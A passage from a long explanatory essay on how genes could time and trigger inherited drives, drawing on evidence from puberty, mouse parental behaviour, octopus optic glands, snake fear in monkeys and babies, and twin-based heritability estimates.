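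A genome can also delay an effect by changing which cells have receptors, even if the amount of hormone stays the same. Women with complete androgen insensitivity show how much depends on receptors. They have a Y chromosome and testes that make plenty of testosterone, but their testosterone receptors don't work, so their bodies look female.

### What starts puberty

Puberty begins in the hypothalamus, where certain neurons release gonadotropin-releasing hormone (GnRH) in pulses. The pulses make the pituitary gland, just below the brain, release two more hormones. These make the ovaries or testes produce sex hormones, which change the body and act on the brain.

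Most of the hormone system that drives puberty is ready years before puberty begins. In human babies it is active for a few months after birth, then goes quiet for years. In *Experimental Induction of Puberty in the Infantile Female Rhesus Monkey*, Wildt, Marshall and Knobil (1980) gave immature monkeys one pulse of the hormone GnRH an hour. The monkeys began to ovulate, and they became immature again when the pulses stopped. Their pituitary glands and ovaries were already developed enough for ovulation and lacked only the GnRH signal.

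The signal depends on kisspeptin, a small protein that makes GnRH neurons release their hormone. *Central Mechanism Controlling Pubertal Onset in Mammals* (Uenoyama, Inoue and colleagues, 2019) describes a group of hypothalamic neurons that produce kisspeptin and two other chemicals. One of these helps the neurons fire in sync and the other inhibits them, and the combination produces pulses. *Changes in the Responsiveness of the Hypothalamic-Pituitary-Gonadal Axis to Kisspeptin-10 Administration* reports that mutations in the human gene for the kisspeptin receptor can cause early, late or absent puberty, depending on their location in the gene. Mice without a working gene for either kisspeptin or its receptor don't go through puberty.

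It is less clear what determines when puberty starts. *The Role of Kisspeptin in the Control of the Hypothalamic-Pituitary-Gonadal Axis* describes how proteins that keep the kisspeptin gene inactive detach and others that help activate it take their place. This resembles the invented example of the protein that runs down, although something must still control when the proteins detach. *Sexual Dimorphism in Kisspeptin Signaling* argues that kisspeptin from the main pulse-generating area is necessary for puberty but doesn't determine its timing. Uenoyama and colleagues call the mechanism an open question.

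Whatever the mechanism is, its timing depends partly on living conditions, even for puberty, the clearest case of an inherited delay in people. In much of nineteenth-century Europe, girls typically had their first period at around 16. Their descendants have it at around 13, mainly because they are better fed and healthier. Their genes can't have changed much in that time.

### Male mice that stop killing pups

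A male mouse that has never mated usually attacks any pups he finds. After mating, he starts looking after pups instead, around the time his own litter is due. Frederick vom Saal (1985), in *Time-Contingent Change in Infanticide and Parental Behavior Induced by Ejaculation in Male Mice*, traced this change to ejaculation about three weeks earlier.

Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014) tested males at several points after mating and found the same pattern (*Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour*).

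| Days after mating | Behaviour towards pups |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | attacked them |
| 10–12 | attacked them |
| 17–20, just before the birth | no attacks, and half the males cared for them |
| 25–27 | all the males cared for them |

When a mated male mouse starts sparing pups depends on how many cycles of light and dark he has lived through since mating, not how many hours have passed. Perrigo, Bryant and vom Saal (1990) showed this in *A Unique Neural Timing System Prevents Male Mice from Harming Their Own Offspring* by keeping mated males under artificial days of 22 or 27 hours. A male therefore doesn't need any idea of fatherhood, or any way to recognize his own young. The number of days since he mated indicates whether nearby pups are likely to be his, and in the right week he will also spare pups that aren't.

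A male mouse has the circuit for parental care before he mates. Wu and colleagues studied virgin males with a genetic defect in the vomeronasal organ, which detects pheromones, the chemical signals animals give off. These males attacked pups much less than normal virgins, and many of them cared for the pups as fathers would. In a normal virgin, then, the scent of pups triggers attack and the circuit for care stays inactive.

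The researchers traced the caring response to neurons that produce the chemical galanin in the medial preoptic area, part of the hypothalamus. They destroyed more than half of these neurons in 14 males and tested the males three weeks after mating. Only 2 of the 14 cared for pups, compared with 9 of 12 males whose neurons were intact. Destroying a similar number of a different kind of neuron in the same area made no difference. Using light to activate the galanin neurons in virgin males prevented attacks in 16 of 18 trials. Without the light, the same males attacked in 18 of 19.

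But these neurons can't cause the whole change. Mated males that had lost most of them stopped caring for pups but didn't start attacking them again, so mating must also suppress attacks through a separate mechanism.

In *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018) found that the galanin neurons form separate pools, each connected mainly to a different part of the brain. Activating one pool made mice groom pups more and virgin males attack pups less, but didn't make the mice work harder to reach pups. Activating another made mice climb a barrier more often to reach pups, but virgin males still attacked them. Activating a third reduced fighting between adult males. The mouse brain evidently controls the drive to reach a pup separately from how the mouse treats it, and a genetic change could alter one without the other.

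Pregnancy prepares the same neurons in females. In *Hormone-Mediated Neural Remodeling Orchestrates Parenting Onset During Pregnancy*, Ammari, Monaca and colleagues (2023) reported that oestrogen and progesterone act on the galanin neurons of pregnant mice. Progesterone makes these neurons grow lasting new connections, and afterwards they respond more strongly and selectively to pups. Pregnancy made the mice more parental only if the hormones could act on these neurons.

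Nobody has found what makes the male's brain change after the delay. *Mating-induced prolactin surge is not required for subsequent neurogenesis in male mice* calls this a fundamental gap. It rules out one proposed link between mating and the growth of new neurons, a surge in the hormone prolactin. Changes in receptors are another candidate. *Social Network Plasticity of Mice Parental Behavior* suggests that males might be more likely to kill pups when some brain areas have more receptors for the hormone oxytocin and others have fewer. The female may also contribute, because the males that Wu and colleagues tested had been living with their mates.

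The mouse easily meets the first two conditions of the working test for an override. Ejaculation starts the delay, and after that, cues from pups trigger care. The male doesn't have to learn either response, and he retrieves the pups to the nest, grooms them and crouches over them without practice. He meets the third condition, priority, in a weaker sense. Care replaces a strong tendency to kill pups, but that tendency is also inherited, so this isn't an example of an inherited response overriding a learned plan.

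Learning can also affect the response. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour*, a 2026 review, describes circuits in which the cortex adjusts the hypothalamus according to context and experience.

### The octopus that stops eating

A female octopus usually breeds once. She fixes her eggs to a hard surface, guards them, strokes them with her suckers and blows water over them. She stops eating while she tends them, and she dies around the time they hatch.

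The optic glands are two small glands between an octopus's eyes and its central brain. In 1977, the psychologist Jerome Wodinsky removed them from female Caribbean two-spot octopuses that were guarding eggs and had stopped feeding. The females abandoned their eggs, started eating again and gained weight, and some mated again. They lived 5.75 months longer than females that still had their glands.

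This is unusually direct evidence. The fasting females could still eat, hunt and mate, but something from the glands was stopping them. The fast is hard to explain as exhaustion or a learned habit, because removing a gland ends it.

Wang and Ragsdale watched females of a related species, the California two-spot octopus, and divided their adult life into four stages (*Multiple optic gland signaling pathways implicated*, 2018).

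1. Before mating, she leaves her den and pounces on crabs.
2. While guarding her eggs, she goes on eating for about 8 days but only grabs crabs that pass the entrance.
3. She stops eating, even with live crabs always available. No female that went four days without eating ever ate again.
4. After about 11 days of fasting, she declines. She leaves her eggs, slams into the corners of the tank, grooms herself excessively and sometimes eats the tips of her own arms.

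Hunger alone doesn't explain the last stage. Females of another species can fast for more than 38 days in a laboratory and stay alert and active.

Wang and Ragsdale measured which genes were active in the glands at each stage and found several changes, whereas Wodinsky's name for the glands, a self-destruct system, suggests one fatal hormone. After mating, genes for several chemicals that affect feeding became much less active, while genes for making steroid hormones became more active. Another gene, for a protein related to insulin signalling, became more active when the fast began. The drop in the feeding chemicals can't explain the fast by itself, because it happened while the females were still eating, but it did coincide with the end of hunting outside the den. These are all correlations, and Wang and Ragsdale had only two samples from the last stage. In 2022 they and two chemists examined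 what the glands produce. According to Popular Science, they found increases in three pathways, which respectively make pregnancy steroids, components of bile acids, and a chemical that the body turns into cholesterol.

Until the octopus matures, part of her brain inhibits these same glands. When the inhibition ends, they swell and make her reproductive organs develop. So one pair of glands produces two large changes at different times of life, and the second depends on her having reproduced.

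The octopus passes the working test more clearly than the mouse. Reproduction is the trigger and acts through the optic glands, though it isn't certain which part of mating or egg-laying starts the process. The female's response is to guard her eggs and stop eating. This takes priority over hunger and everything she has learned about catching crabs, and she usually dies of it. The main weakness in the evidence is that researchers have tested few species. *Cephalopods as Predators* reported in 2017 that nobody had repeated Wodinsky's operation in other cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and squid.

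The time an octopus spends guarding her eggs varies widely. *Deep-Sea Octopus (Graneledone boreopacifica) Conducts the Longest-Known Egg-Brooding Period of Any Animal* describes a female that researchers found guarding the same clutch on each of 18 visits over about four and a half years.

### Sex hormones and sexual desire in people

Researchers can test what sex hormones do in healthy people by temporarily suppressing and replacing them, without removing any glands. Joel Finkelstein and colleagues did this in *Gonadal Steroids and Body Composition, Strength, and Sexual Function in Men* (2013). They gave 198 healthy men aged 20 to 50 a drug that suppresses the body's own testosterone, then randomly assigned them to a placebo gel or one of four doses of testosterone for 16 weeks. The less testosterone the men received, the more their sexual desire fell. Another 202 men had the same treatment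 plus a drug that stops the body from turning testosterone into oestrogen, and their results showed that part of the fall in desire came from losing oestrogen.

Testosterone replacement has a modest effect on sexual desire in older men. Snyder, Bhasin and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Testosterone Treatment in Older Men*, studied men aged 65 or over with low testosterone. Among the 470 men in the sexual function part of the trial, testosterone raised desire by about 3 points more than placebo on a 33-point scale. The effect in women is also modest. Islam, Bell and colleagues (2019), in *Safety and Efficacy of Testosterone for Women*, combined 36 trials with 8,480 participants. Testosterone increased desire, and women past the menopause who took it had about one more satisfying sexual experience a month than those who took a placebo or another treatment.

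Adolescents whose bodies haven't started producing sex hormones are the closest human equivalent to the monkeys that received GnRH. In *Effects of Estrogen or Testosterone on Self-Reported Sexual Responses and Behaviors in Hypogonadal Adolescents* (1998), Jordan Finkelstein and colleagues gave about fifty of them either testosterone or oestrogen, alternating with placebo. Boys on testosterone had more wet dreams and reported more touching, but most other measures hardly changed, and oestrogen had even less effect on the girls. Each dose lasted only three months, and a shy fifteen-year-old may not act on a new desire in that time or report it. Still, this counts against the idea that hormones switch on adult sexual behaviour the way light switched off attacks in mice.

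Some attraction also begins before the ovaries and testes become fully active. McClintock and Herdt (1996), in *Rethinking Puberty*, found that adults typically recalled their first sexual attraction at about ten. They suggested that adrenal hormones, which start to rise a few years earlier, might be responsible. But adults' memories of being ten aren't very reliable, and children of that age are also learning about romance from the people around them.

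Together, these trials suggest that sex hormones affect how strongly people want sex, but not whom they want. In the 1940s, some doctors gave testosterone to gay men, hoping to make them attracted to women. *Limitations and Complications of Organotherapy in Male Homosexuality* (Glass and Johnson, 1944) reported that this treatment failed, and several patients said their desire for men had grown stronger. The study was small and had no control group, but nothing since has shown that adult hormone treatment reliably redirects attraction. Hormones before birth might still influence whom people are attracted to, as they influenced mating in guinea pigs.

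Hormones don't supply a plan for acting on sexual desire. A teenager with rising testosterone still has to learn how to start a conversation, and what counts as flirting in one school may be an insult in another. Sexual desire is therefore a drive, like hunger, rather than an override, although particular reflexes of arousal come closer to being overrides.

Pope suggested that sexual desires appear late mostly because reward circuitry changes at particular times, possibly with some hardcoded biases in attention. The simple learning rule shows how this could work. Suppose that sitting next to a certain classmate brings a boy no reward when he is eight (r = 0) and a reward of 1 when he is fourteen. If his learning rate is 0.5, his estimate V stays at 0 throughout primary school, then rises to 0.875 after three lessons next to the classmate at fourteen. Genetically timed development has changed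 only r, while the learning rule and the classmate have stayed the same.

Kohl and colleagues' findings in mice fit this suggestion fairly well. Some of the reward-related areas that send signals to the galanin neurons were active when parents were with pups, but not when virgin females were. The evidence in people is less direct, because a trial that measures desire can't show whether a hormone changed reward, attention or something else.

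A drive might appear without any new reward, since the rats that suddenly craved salt approached the lever before they had tasted any. If hormones work in a similar way, a boy could become interested in a girl he has known for years without anything new happening between them. He would already know a lot about her, and the hormones would change how much that knowledge mattered to him.

### How selection changes with age

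W. D. Hamilton, whose rule about helping relatives came up earlier, also worked out how strongly selection acts at different ages. In *The Moulding of Senescence by Natural Selection* (1966), he considered a gene that slightly changes the chance of surviving at age *a*. The strength of selection on it is

s(a) = (1/T) × Σ e^(−rx) l(x) m(x), summed over all ages x greater than a

Here l(x) is the chance that a newborn girl survives to age x, m(x) is the average number of daughters a woman has at that age, and T is the average age of mothers when their daughters are born. In this formula, *r* is the growth rate of the population, not a reward or a degree of relatedness. If the population stays the same size, *r* is 0 and the term e^(−rx) is 1. The sum is then the number of daughters still to come, averaged over all girls born.

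Suppose, using invented figures, that women can have daughters only at 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40, and that each girl born has on average 0.25, 0.30, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05 daughters at those ages. These averages add up to 1, which keeps the population steady, and T is 27.25 years.

| Age at which the gene affects survival | Daughters still to come | s(a) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.037 |
| 22 | 0.75 | 0.028 |
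| 27 | 0.45 | 0.017 |
| 32 | 0.20 | 0.007 |
| 37 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 45 | 0 | 0 |

A gene that reduces survival by 1% at age 10 reduces the number of daughters women have by 1%. The same reduction in survival at 32 lowers that number by only 0.2%, because most daughters are born before their mothers reach that age, and at 45 it has no effect.

Hamilton found a similar decline for genes that affect fertility. Having an extra daughter at 20 adds more to a gene's spread than having one at 40, because fewer women survive to 40. Selection should therefore strongly favour whatever makes people mate and look after their young at the start of their reproductive lives. It should also favour a drive that works the first time, since an animal caring for its first litter has no earlier litters of its own to learn from.

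The formula also suggests why such a drive would stay off until then. Sexual motivation in a seven-year-old could cause injury or waste time and energy without producing children, at an age when selection on survival is strongest.

After the last birth, s(a) is zero, so selection doesn't act on what a drive does to the parent. The female octopus is an extreme case. Once her eggs can survive without her, the formula assigns no loss of fitness to a process that kills her. Selection may have favoured her death, perhaps because it stops her from eating her own young, or her death may be a side effect that selection never removed. Neither Wodinsky's experiment nor Hamilton's formula shows which explanation is right.

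People are different because their children need them for so long. The formula counts only births, so a woman of 45 with a five-year-old has a value of zero in the table, although the child might die without her. Ronald Lee's *Rethinking the Evolutionary Theory of Aging* (2003) extended the theory to include the food and care that older people give to the young. When these are counted, selection can keep acting on parents and grandparents well after the last birth. We would then expect the desire for sex to matter less with age, while the desire to look after children could stay useful for decades.

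### Settling down at twenty-three

Turner gave the wish to settle down at twenty-three as an example of something selection can't act on directly. How a genome could specify the age is a different problem from how it could specify the wish.

A genome can make a change likely in early adulthood by starting puberty and letting brain circuits mature slowly afterwards. It can also tie the change to an event instead of an age, as in male mice, voles that bond with a mate, human parents whose hormones change around a birth, and fish that change when they gain status. But it has no direct way to specify an exact age, such as twenty-three, and food and health can shift even puberty by several years.

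The age at which people actually settle down changes much more. According to the US Census Bureau, the median American woman married for the first time at about 20 in the mid-1950s and at about 28 in the early 2020s. Genes can't explain an eight-year shift in under seventy years. Education, contraception, wages, housing and changes in what people expect of one another are much more likely causes. Marriage is only one way of settling down, and people now often live together first, but that change isn't genetic either.

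"Settling down" is harder to specify than an age because it is a learned concept that can involve a wedding, a lease or giving up a job abroad. No hormone could carry a description of these. But a genome could strengthen a person's desire for sex, make time with a particular partner more rewarding, or make a baby's face harder to ignore. Someone who feels all three changes at twenty-three, and whose friends are getting married, might well decide to settle down, and could feel as if they had always been going to do so.

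## How to tell an inherited response from a learned one

Introspection is a poor way to find out whether a wish is inherited or learned. Someone who settles down at twenty-three may feel that they were always going to, but people can feel just as strongly about a religion they learned from their parents. Researchers have better tests, though each has sometimes led to wrong conclusions.

Carruthers reports a warning from the philosopher Paul Griffiths that people use "innate" to mean three different things: that a trait develops in almost any surroundings, that a whole species shares it, or that it evolved because it was useful. Griffiths gives many real examples of traits that fit one or two of these descriptions but not all three. So a test may show, for example, that a response is universal without showing that it is an adaptation or that the genome builds a circuit for it.

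### Raising animals without the experience

One test is to withhold an experience from an animal and see whether the behaviour appears anyway. An inherited response should appear in a recognizable form the first time the animal meets its trigger, while a learned one should be missing or clumsy until the animal has practised. Oldfield mice that have never touched sand, for example, still dig their species' burrow.

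Douglas Spalding, a Victorian tutor, was among the first to test whether animals could perform a behaviour they had had no chance to practise. According to Kohn's (2024) history of the debate over instinct, Spalding kept swallows in boxes too small for them to stretch their wings and blindfolded newly hatched chicks. The swallows flew soon after he let them out, and the chicks readily tracked and pecked at moving things once he removed the blindfolds. In the 1920s Leonard Carmichael drugged salamander embryos so that they couldn't move while they developed. Once the drug wore off, they reportedly swam just like undrugged ones.

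Konrad Lorenz and other early ethologists relied heavily on results like these. In 1953 Daniel Lehrman, a doctoral student in New York, objected in *A Critique of Konrad Lorenz's Theory of Instinctive Behavior* that nobody can isolate an animal from everything. A chick alone in an incubator still has light, gravity and its own body. If it behaves normally, that shows only that it didn't need the things it went without.

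Lehrman's best-known example was pecking. A newly hatched chick pecks by lunging with its head, opening and closing its bill, and swallowing. The Chinese psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo had watched these movements develop inside the egg. *Zing-Yang Kuo and behavior epigenesis based on animal experiments* (Qian, Chen and Guo, 2018) says he was the first to record a way of opening an egg without harming the embryo. At about three days, the embryo's head rests on its chest, and each heartbeat moves it up and down. The head soon starts to nod actively when touched. Later the bill opens and closes with the nods, which lets fluid into the throat, and by about the ninth day the embryo swallows. Lehrman suggested that pecking grows out of these movements, so the heartbeat might explain part of what Lorenz attributed to the genes.

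But Kuo only watched the embryos. To show that the heartbeat matters, he would have had to stop it from moving the head and see whether the chick still pecked. Viktor Hamburger and colleagues came closer to such a test in 1966. They cut off all sensory input to the part of the spinal cord that moves a chick embryo's legs, and the legs kept moving much as usual for days. That counts against the idea that stimulation produces an embryo's early leg movements.

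Even if the heartbeat is necessary, the chick may not be learning from it. Kohn explains that people who believe in innate behaviour usually distinguish experiences that merely support development from those that shape it. A computer needs a socket and a desk, but neither determines which programs it runs. Similarly, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that lungs grow properly only if the air contains the right gases at the right pressure, but that it would be peculiar to say they learn their structure from the air.

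### Ducklings that hear themselves

Gilbert Gottlieb, who took up Kuo's methods, found a response that experience does shape. Mallard ducklings follow their mother's assembly call out of the nest, and they prefer it to the calls of other species even if they hatched alone in an incubator. Lorenz would have called this preference innate. But duck embryos make sounds before they hatch, and Gottlieb wondered whether hearing themselves affected the preference. He silenced some embryos by putting surgical glue on the membranes that produce the voice.

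*Developmental and dynamic systems*, a 2026 review, reports that the silenced ducklings had no preference for the mother's call, and that they preferred the chicken if they had heard a chicken's call while still in the egg. Gottlieb's own papers from the 1970s describe a narrower problem. The ducklings were less sensitive to the higher frequencies in the mother's call and to its rhythm, and some of this improved with age.

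The embryos needed a quite specific experience. When Gottlieb played silenced embryos a recording of a duckling's call at a constant four notes a second, they took longer after hatching to develop the normal preference. Embryos that heard the call at 2.1, 4 and 5.8 notes a second, closer to the natural variation, had the preference 24 hours after hatching. They also needed to hear the call's changes in pitch, not just its rhythm.

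The duckling differs from the lung because the sounds a silenced duckling hears in the egg can change which mother it prefers, whereas air doesn't determine a lung's shape. Carruthers defines learning minimally, as any process that extracts information from input according to some set of rules, and by that definition the ducklings learn. But the genome provides the voice they learn from. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of research on birds that can walk and feed soon after hatching, treats the same experiments as evidence of inherited tuning, since very little experience is enough to direct the duckling to its own species. The result could reasonably count as an inherited bias in learning or as convergent learning, but it doesn't fit a circuit that works without any learning, which the isolation test had seemed to show.

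Hearing in the egg is probably common. *Prenatal auditory learning in avian vocal learners and non-learners* reports that embryos of varied bird species, including Japanese quail and little penguins, responded more strongly to their own species' calls than to others, and gradually stopped responding to a repeated sound.

*How Not to Identify Innate Behaviors* (Senchuk, 1986) examines Lorenz's 1965 defence of the isolation test. Male sticklebacks have red bellies when they are rivals. If a stickleback that has never seen a rival attacks the first red-bellied dummy it meets, Lorenz concluded, it must have inherited some information about rivals. If it doesn't attack, we can't conclude that sticklebacks learn to fight, because the experimenter may have damaged the fish's development or failed to provide the right conditions.

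An animal raised without the chance to practise a behaviour may fail to perform it even if the behaviour is inherited. Bernard Riess raised rats with nothing to carry or manipulate, and they failed to build nests when he later gave them strips of paper. Lehrman cited this as evidence that nest-building depends on experience. Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt then found that such rats do build nests when tested in their home cage, whereas in an unfamiliar cage they are too busy exploring to build.

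The first half is less secure. Lorenz accepted that an embryo might learn from something inside the egg, but he argued that the genome must then have determined what it learned, acting as an "innate schoolmarm". Senchuk replied with an imaginary chick that learns to peck at red seeds by pecking at red spots inside its shell, which form only if the temperature outside stays within certain limits. A chick that hatched in good weather would peck at the first red seed it saw, and the experimenter would call this innate, even though the learning had depended on the weather. Senchuk admits that the example is far-fetched. Gottlieb's ducklings are a real case of learning inside the egg, but the genome controls a duckling's voice much more closely than it controls the weather, so Lorenz's answer works fairly well for them.

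Kuo's experiments on kittens show how much rearing can change a behaviour that looks instinctive. Of 21 kittens that grew up watching their mothers kill rats, 18 became rat-killers themselves. Of 18 that grew up with a rat as a companion, only 3 did. Among 20 kittens that grew up alone, 9 killed rats without ever having seen it done, which gives little support to Kuo's view that psychologists should give up the concept of instinct.

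Researchers can't raise children this way, and *Origins of Knowledge* points out that they can't fully do it with monkeys either, for ethical and practical reasons. In rodents, growing up in darkness prevents the visual cortex from maturing normally, which is the kind of damage Lorenz warned about. In humans, researchers mostly depend on cases that arise by accident. Carruthers describes deaf children who grow up among hearing people with no sign language to learn. They invent their own gestures, which their carers often copy, and use them to tell stories and talk about things that aren't there. These gestures have some, but not all, of the properties of a language. An inherited drive to communicate explains this better than a ready-made language would. But these children still see people point, nod and take turns, so Lehrman's objection applies to them too.

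### How monkeys and babies respond to snakes

Fear of snakes is common, often excessive and probably useful, since snakes have killed primates for millions of years. It can also override a plan, as when someone cuts a walk short because of a harmless grass snake. It would be a good example of a hardcoded override if monkeys were born with it.

Most rhesus monkeys aren't born afraid of snakes. In the 1980s Susan Mineka and colleagues found that monkeys born in the wild wouldn't reach past a snake to get food, while most monkeys born in the laboratory did so calmly. Young laboratory monkeys usually became afraid of snakes after watching their wild-born parents panic at them.

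In *Selective Associations in the Observational Conditioning of Fear in Rhesus Monkeys*, Cook and Mineka (1990) tested whether monkeys would learn to fear anything by watching another monkey's fear. They edited videotapes so that the same frightened monkey seemed to react either to a toy snake or to artificial flowers. Laboratory monkeys that watched the snake version came to fear snakes, but those that watched the flower version didn't come to fear flowers. In a similar experiment published a year earlier, monkeys learned to fear a toy crocodile but not a toy rabbit.

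The best explanation for this is an inherited bias in learning. If the fear were hardcoded, the monkeys wouldn't have needed the videotape. If they learned by a general rule that treats everything alike, the flowers should have worked as well as the snake. Cook and Mineka also found that monkeys learned to use pictures of flowers to get food as quickly as pictures of snakes, which suggests that they hadn't simply failed to notice the flowers.

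The simple learning rule shows how such a bias might work. Suppose that watching a frightened monkey provides a fear signal of 1, and that the learning rate is 0.5 for snakes and 0.1 for flowers (both rates are invented). After three viewings, the fear of snakes is 0.875 and the fear of flowers is 0.271. The genome could produce this difference without specifying the fear itself, using a crude detector that makes the monkey pay attention to long, coiled shapes. If the bias only affects the speed of learning, though, flowers should eventually become frightening too.

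Nelson, Shelton and Kalin (2003) found in *Individual Differences in the Responses of Naïve Rhesus Monkeys to Snakes* that most laboratory-born monkeys became slightly more cautious the first time they saw a snake, and a few reacted as strongly as wild-born ones. These reactions faded quickly when nothing happened. Some monkeys may therefore inherit a weak response that experience either strengthens or removes.

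Research on babies supports a similar conclusion. In *The Narrow Fellow in the Grass*, DeLoache and LoBue (2009) showed babies films of snakes and other animals. Without a voice playing, the babies showed no sign of fear of the snakes. But they looked at the snakes for longer when they heard a frightened voice than when they heard a happy one, and the voice made no such difference for the other animals. In *Do Infants Find Snakes Aversive?*, Thrasher and LoBue (2016) found that babies' heart rates were lowest during films of snakes, especially with a frightened voice. This suggests attention rather than fear, because a baby's heart rate usually falls when the baby is paying attention and rises when the baby is afraid.

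Hoehl and colleagues (2017), in *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, found that six-month-olds' pupils widened more at pictures of snakes than of fish, and more at spiders than at flowers. They interpreted this as a stress response, but pupils also widen when something is interesting. Six-month-olds have already learned some things, but probably not much about snakes. Overall, the evidence suggests that people and monkeys inherit a readiness to notice snakes and to connect them with fear, but learn most of the fear itself.

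This should make us cautious about other emotions that seem hardwired. Terror of snakes is widespread, plausibly adaptive and hard to resist, yet adults who have it learned much of it from other people.

### Switching circuits on and off

If a particular circuit produces an override, activating the circuit should produce the response without the usual trigger, and silencing it should prevent the response without impairing other abilities. A behaviour that depends on general learning may have no small group of cells that controls it and little else.

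Activating the galanin neurons in virgin male mice stopped them from attacking pups. *Functional identification of an aggression locus in the mouse hypothalamus* (Lin, Boyle and colleagues, 2011) reports that when light activated a different group of hypothalamic neurons, male mice attacked females, castrated males and even an inflated glove. Silencing the same area reduced attacks on ordinary rivals. Activating the neurons provides stronger evidence than a correlation between brain activity and fighting, because it is hard to explain why a mouse attacks a glove whenever the light comes on unless those neurons can cause attacks.

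Stimulating a circuit can show that it causes a behaviour, but not whether the circuit was inherited or learned. In *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012) gave mice shocks in one box and labelled the neurons that were active at the time. When they later activated those neurons with light in a different, safe box, the mice froze. The mice had learned to fear the first box that same week, so a circuit that triggers a behaviour when stimulated can be entirely a product of experience.

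Experimenters can deal with this problem by testing animals that haven't had the relevant experience, or by using a genetic label that marks the same type of cell in every animal. Both methods can strengthen the case for inheritance, but learning can alter even the hypothalamus. *Social behaviour shapes hypothalamic neural ensemble representations of conspecific sex* (Remedios and colleagues, 2017) reports recordings from the part of the hypothalamus that controls attack in male mice. In mice with no social experience, meeting a male and meeting a female activated overlapping groups of neurons. The groups separated as the mice gained experience, and half an hour of sexual experience with a female was enough to start the separation. These mice seem to inherit a circuit for attack but need experience to learn which mice to attack.

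Silencing or damaging a brain region can remove a response even if the region doesn't encode it, because the region may keep the animal awake or move its muscles. The results on parental care in mice help address this problem, because destroying a similar number of other neurons in the same area made no difference.

Doctors put electrodes into people's brains to treat illness, and they choose the locations for that purpose. *Transient Acute Depression Induced by High-Frequency Deep-Brain Stimulation* (Bejjani and colleagues, 1999) describes a Parkinson's patient whose doctors turned on an electrode slightly below the intended spot. Within seconds she began to cry and said that she no longer wanted to live. She recovered within about a minute and a half after they turned it off. This is striking evidence that a current in the brainstem can completely change a person's mood, but it comes from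 one patient. The current also affects every kind of cell and passing nerve fibre near the electrode, so we can't tell from this case which circuit was responsible.

Brain damage provides some further evidence. A woman known as S.M. lost the amygdala on both sides of her brain to a rare disease. *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (Feinstein et al., 2011) reports that when researchers took her to an exotic pet shop, she held a snake with fascination, although she had always said she hated snakes. But *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage* (Feinstein et al., 2013) reports that she and two other patients with similar damage panicked when they breathed air containing 35% carbon dioxide. Panic about suffocation evidently doesn't need the amygdala. These results fit the view that breathing has a hardcoded override and that fear of snakes depends on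 a system for learning, but they don't prove it, because the amygdala may also carry some inherited responses.

The best test available for mice is almost unusable for the human behaviour Raemon described, because nobody has been able to switch one specific circuit on and off in a healthy person to see how an attachment changes. Drugs and hormones can reach people's brains without surgery, as in the trials that suppressed and replaced men's testosterone, but they act on many circuits at once.

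### Comparing cultures

An override should have the same trigger and form in every society, even if people suppress it, whereas a response that depends on teaching or surroundings should vary with them. This test is attractive for studying human behaviour because anthropologists can compare societies without performing surgery on anyone.

Similar behaviour across cultures is weaker evidence of an inherited response than it seems. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that hunters everywhere throw their spears pointed end first without needing a gene for it. People in different places have similar bodies and live under the same physics, so they can all learn the same habit independently. Differences between cultures can also mislead, because they may come from how researchers ran the test.

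Many psychologists, for example, accepted the suggestion by Segall and colleagues that people learn to see the Müller-Lyer illusion by living among square corners. *The Weirdest People in the World?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) used the illusion as a leading example in its argument that psychologists rely too heavily on unusual Western volunteers. If even the apparent length of a line depends on culture, love probably does too.

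Amir and Firestone (2025) reassessed this evidence in *Is Visual Perception WEIRD?* and concluded that culture doesn't cause the illusion. They made several arguments.

- Many other animals, including fish and birds, respond as if they see the illusion, and they don't grow up in buildings.
- The illusion still works if curves or circles replace the arrowheads, so it doesn't need anything that looks like a corner.
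- People also experience it by touch, including people who have been blind from birth.

- The original results were inconsistent. Researchers in different places carried out the test differently, and in some societies children saw a stronger illusion than adults, although adults had lived among the corners for longer.

This is a convincing case against the theory about corners, but it's less decisive about whether the illusion is inherited. Artificial vision systems that learn to recognize objects from images can develop a version of it, so it may result from any efficient way of processing shapes. The children saw the illusion soon after surgery gave them sight, so they are unlikely to have learned it slowly through vision. But the illusion also works by touch, and they had handled objects for years, so they could have learned it that way.

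Culture may still affect perception. Kroupin and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Illusions Reveal Wide Range of Cross-Cultural Differences in Visual Perception*, showed people a pattern that can look like either rectangles or circles. Most people in Britain and the United States saw rectangles first, while Himba villagers in Namibia mostly saw circles. For any particular response, researchers have to check what differs between the societies and whether they measured the response in the same way, because even a fifty-year-old textbook example can fail both checks.

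### What heritability measures

In 2022 Miller argued that heritability research refutes Turner and Pope's account of human values. He considered their account a version of the blank slate, in which people inherit a few crude rewards and learn everything else they care about. If it were right, he reasoned, genes should have less influence as people grow older and gain experience. But the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Personality traits are about 40% heritable, and political, religious and moral attitudes are moderately heritable too.

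Heritability is the share of the differences in a trait within a population that goes with genetic differences:

h² = Var(G) / Var(P)

Var(P) is how much people vary in the trait, and Var(G) is the part of that variation associated with their genes. Researchers often estimate it from twins. Identical twins share essentially all their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. The extra similarity of identical twins therefore reflects about half of the genetic effect, and doubling it gives

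h² ≈ 2(r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ is the correlation between identical twins and r₂ the correlation between fraternal twins. If these are 0.60 and 0.35, the heritability is 0.50. The home the twins share accounts for 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, and the remaining 0.40 comes from experiences they don't share and from errors of measurement.

*Meta-analysis of the heritability of human traits based on fifty years of twin studies* (Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, 2015) combined almost every twin study from the previous fifty years. It covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, many of whom took part in more than one study. The average heritability was 49%. The average estimate for the effect of the shared home was about 17%, which is small but larger than Miller suggested when he described the effect as typically negligible.

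Researchers who use twins to estimate genetic influence assume that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than fraternal twins', except where the twins' genes make them so. Kohn lists this among the assumptions researchers make in advance instead of measuring what each twin experienced. If parents and friends treat identical twins more alike simply because they look alike, the formula counts any resulting similarity in behaviour as genetic.

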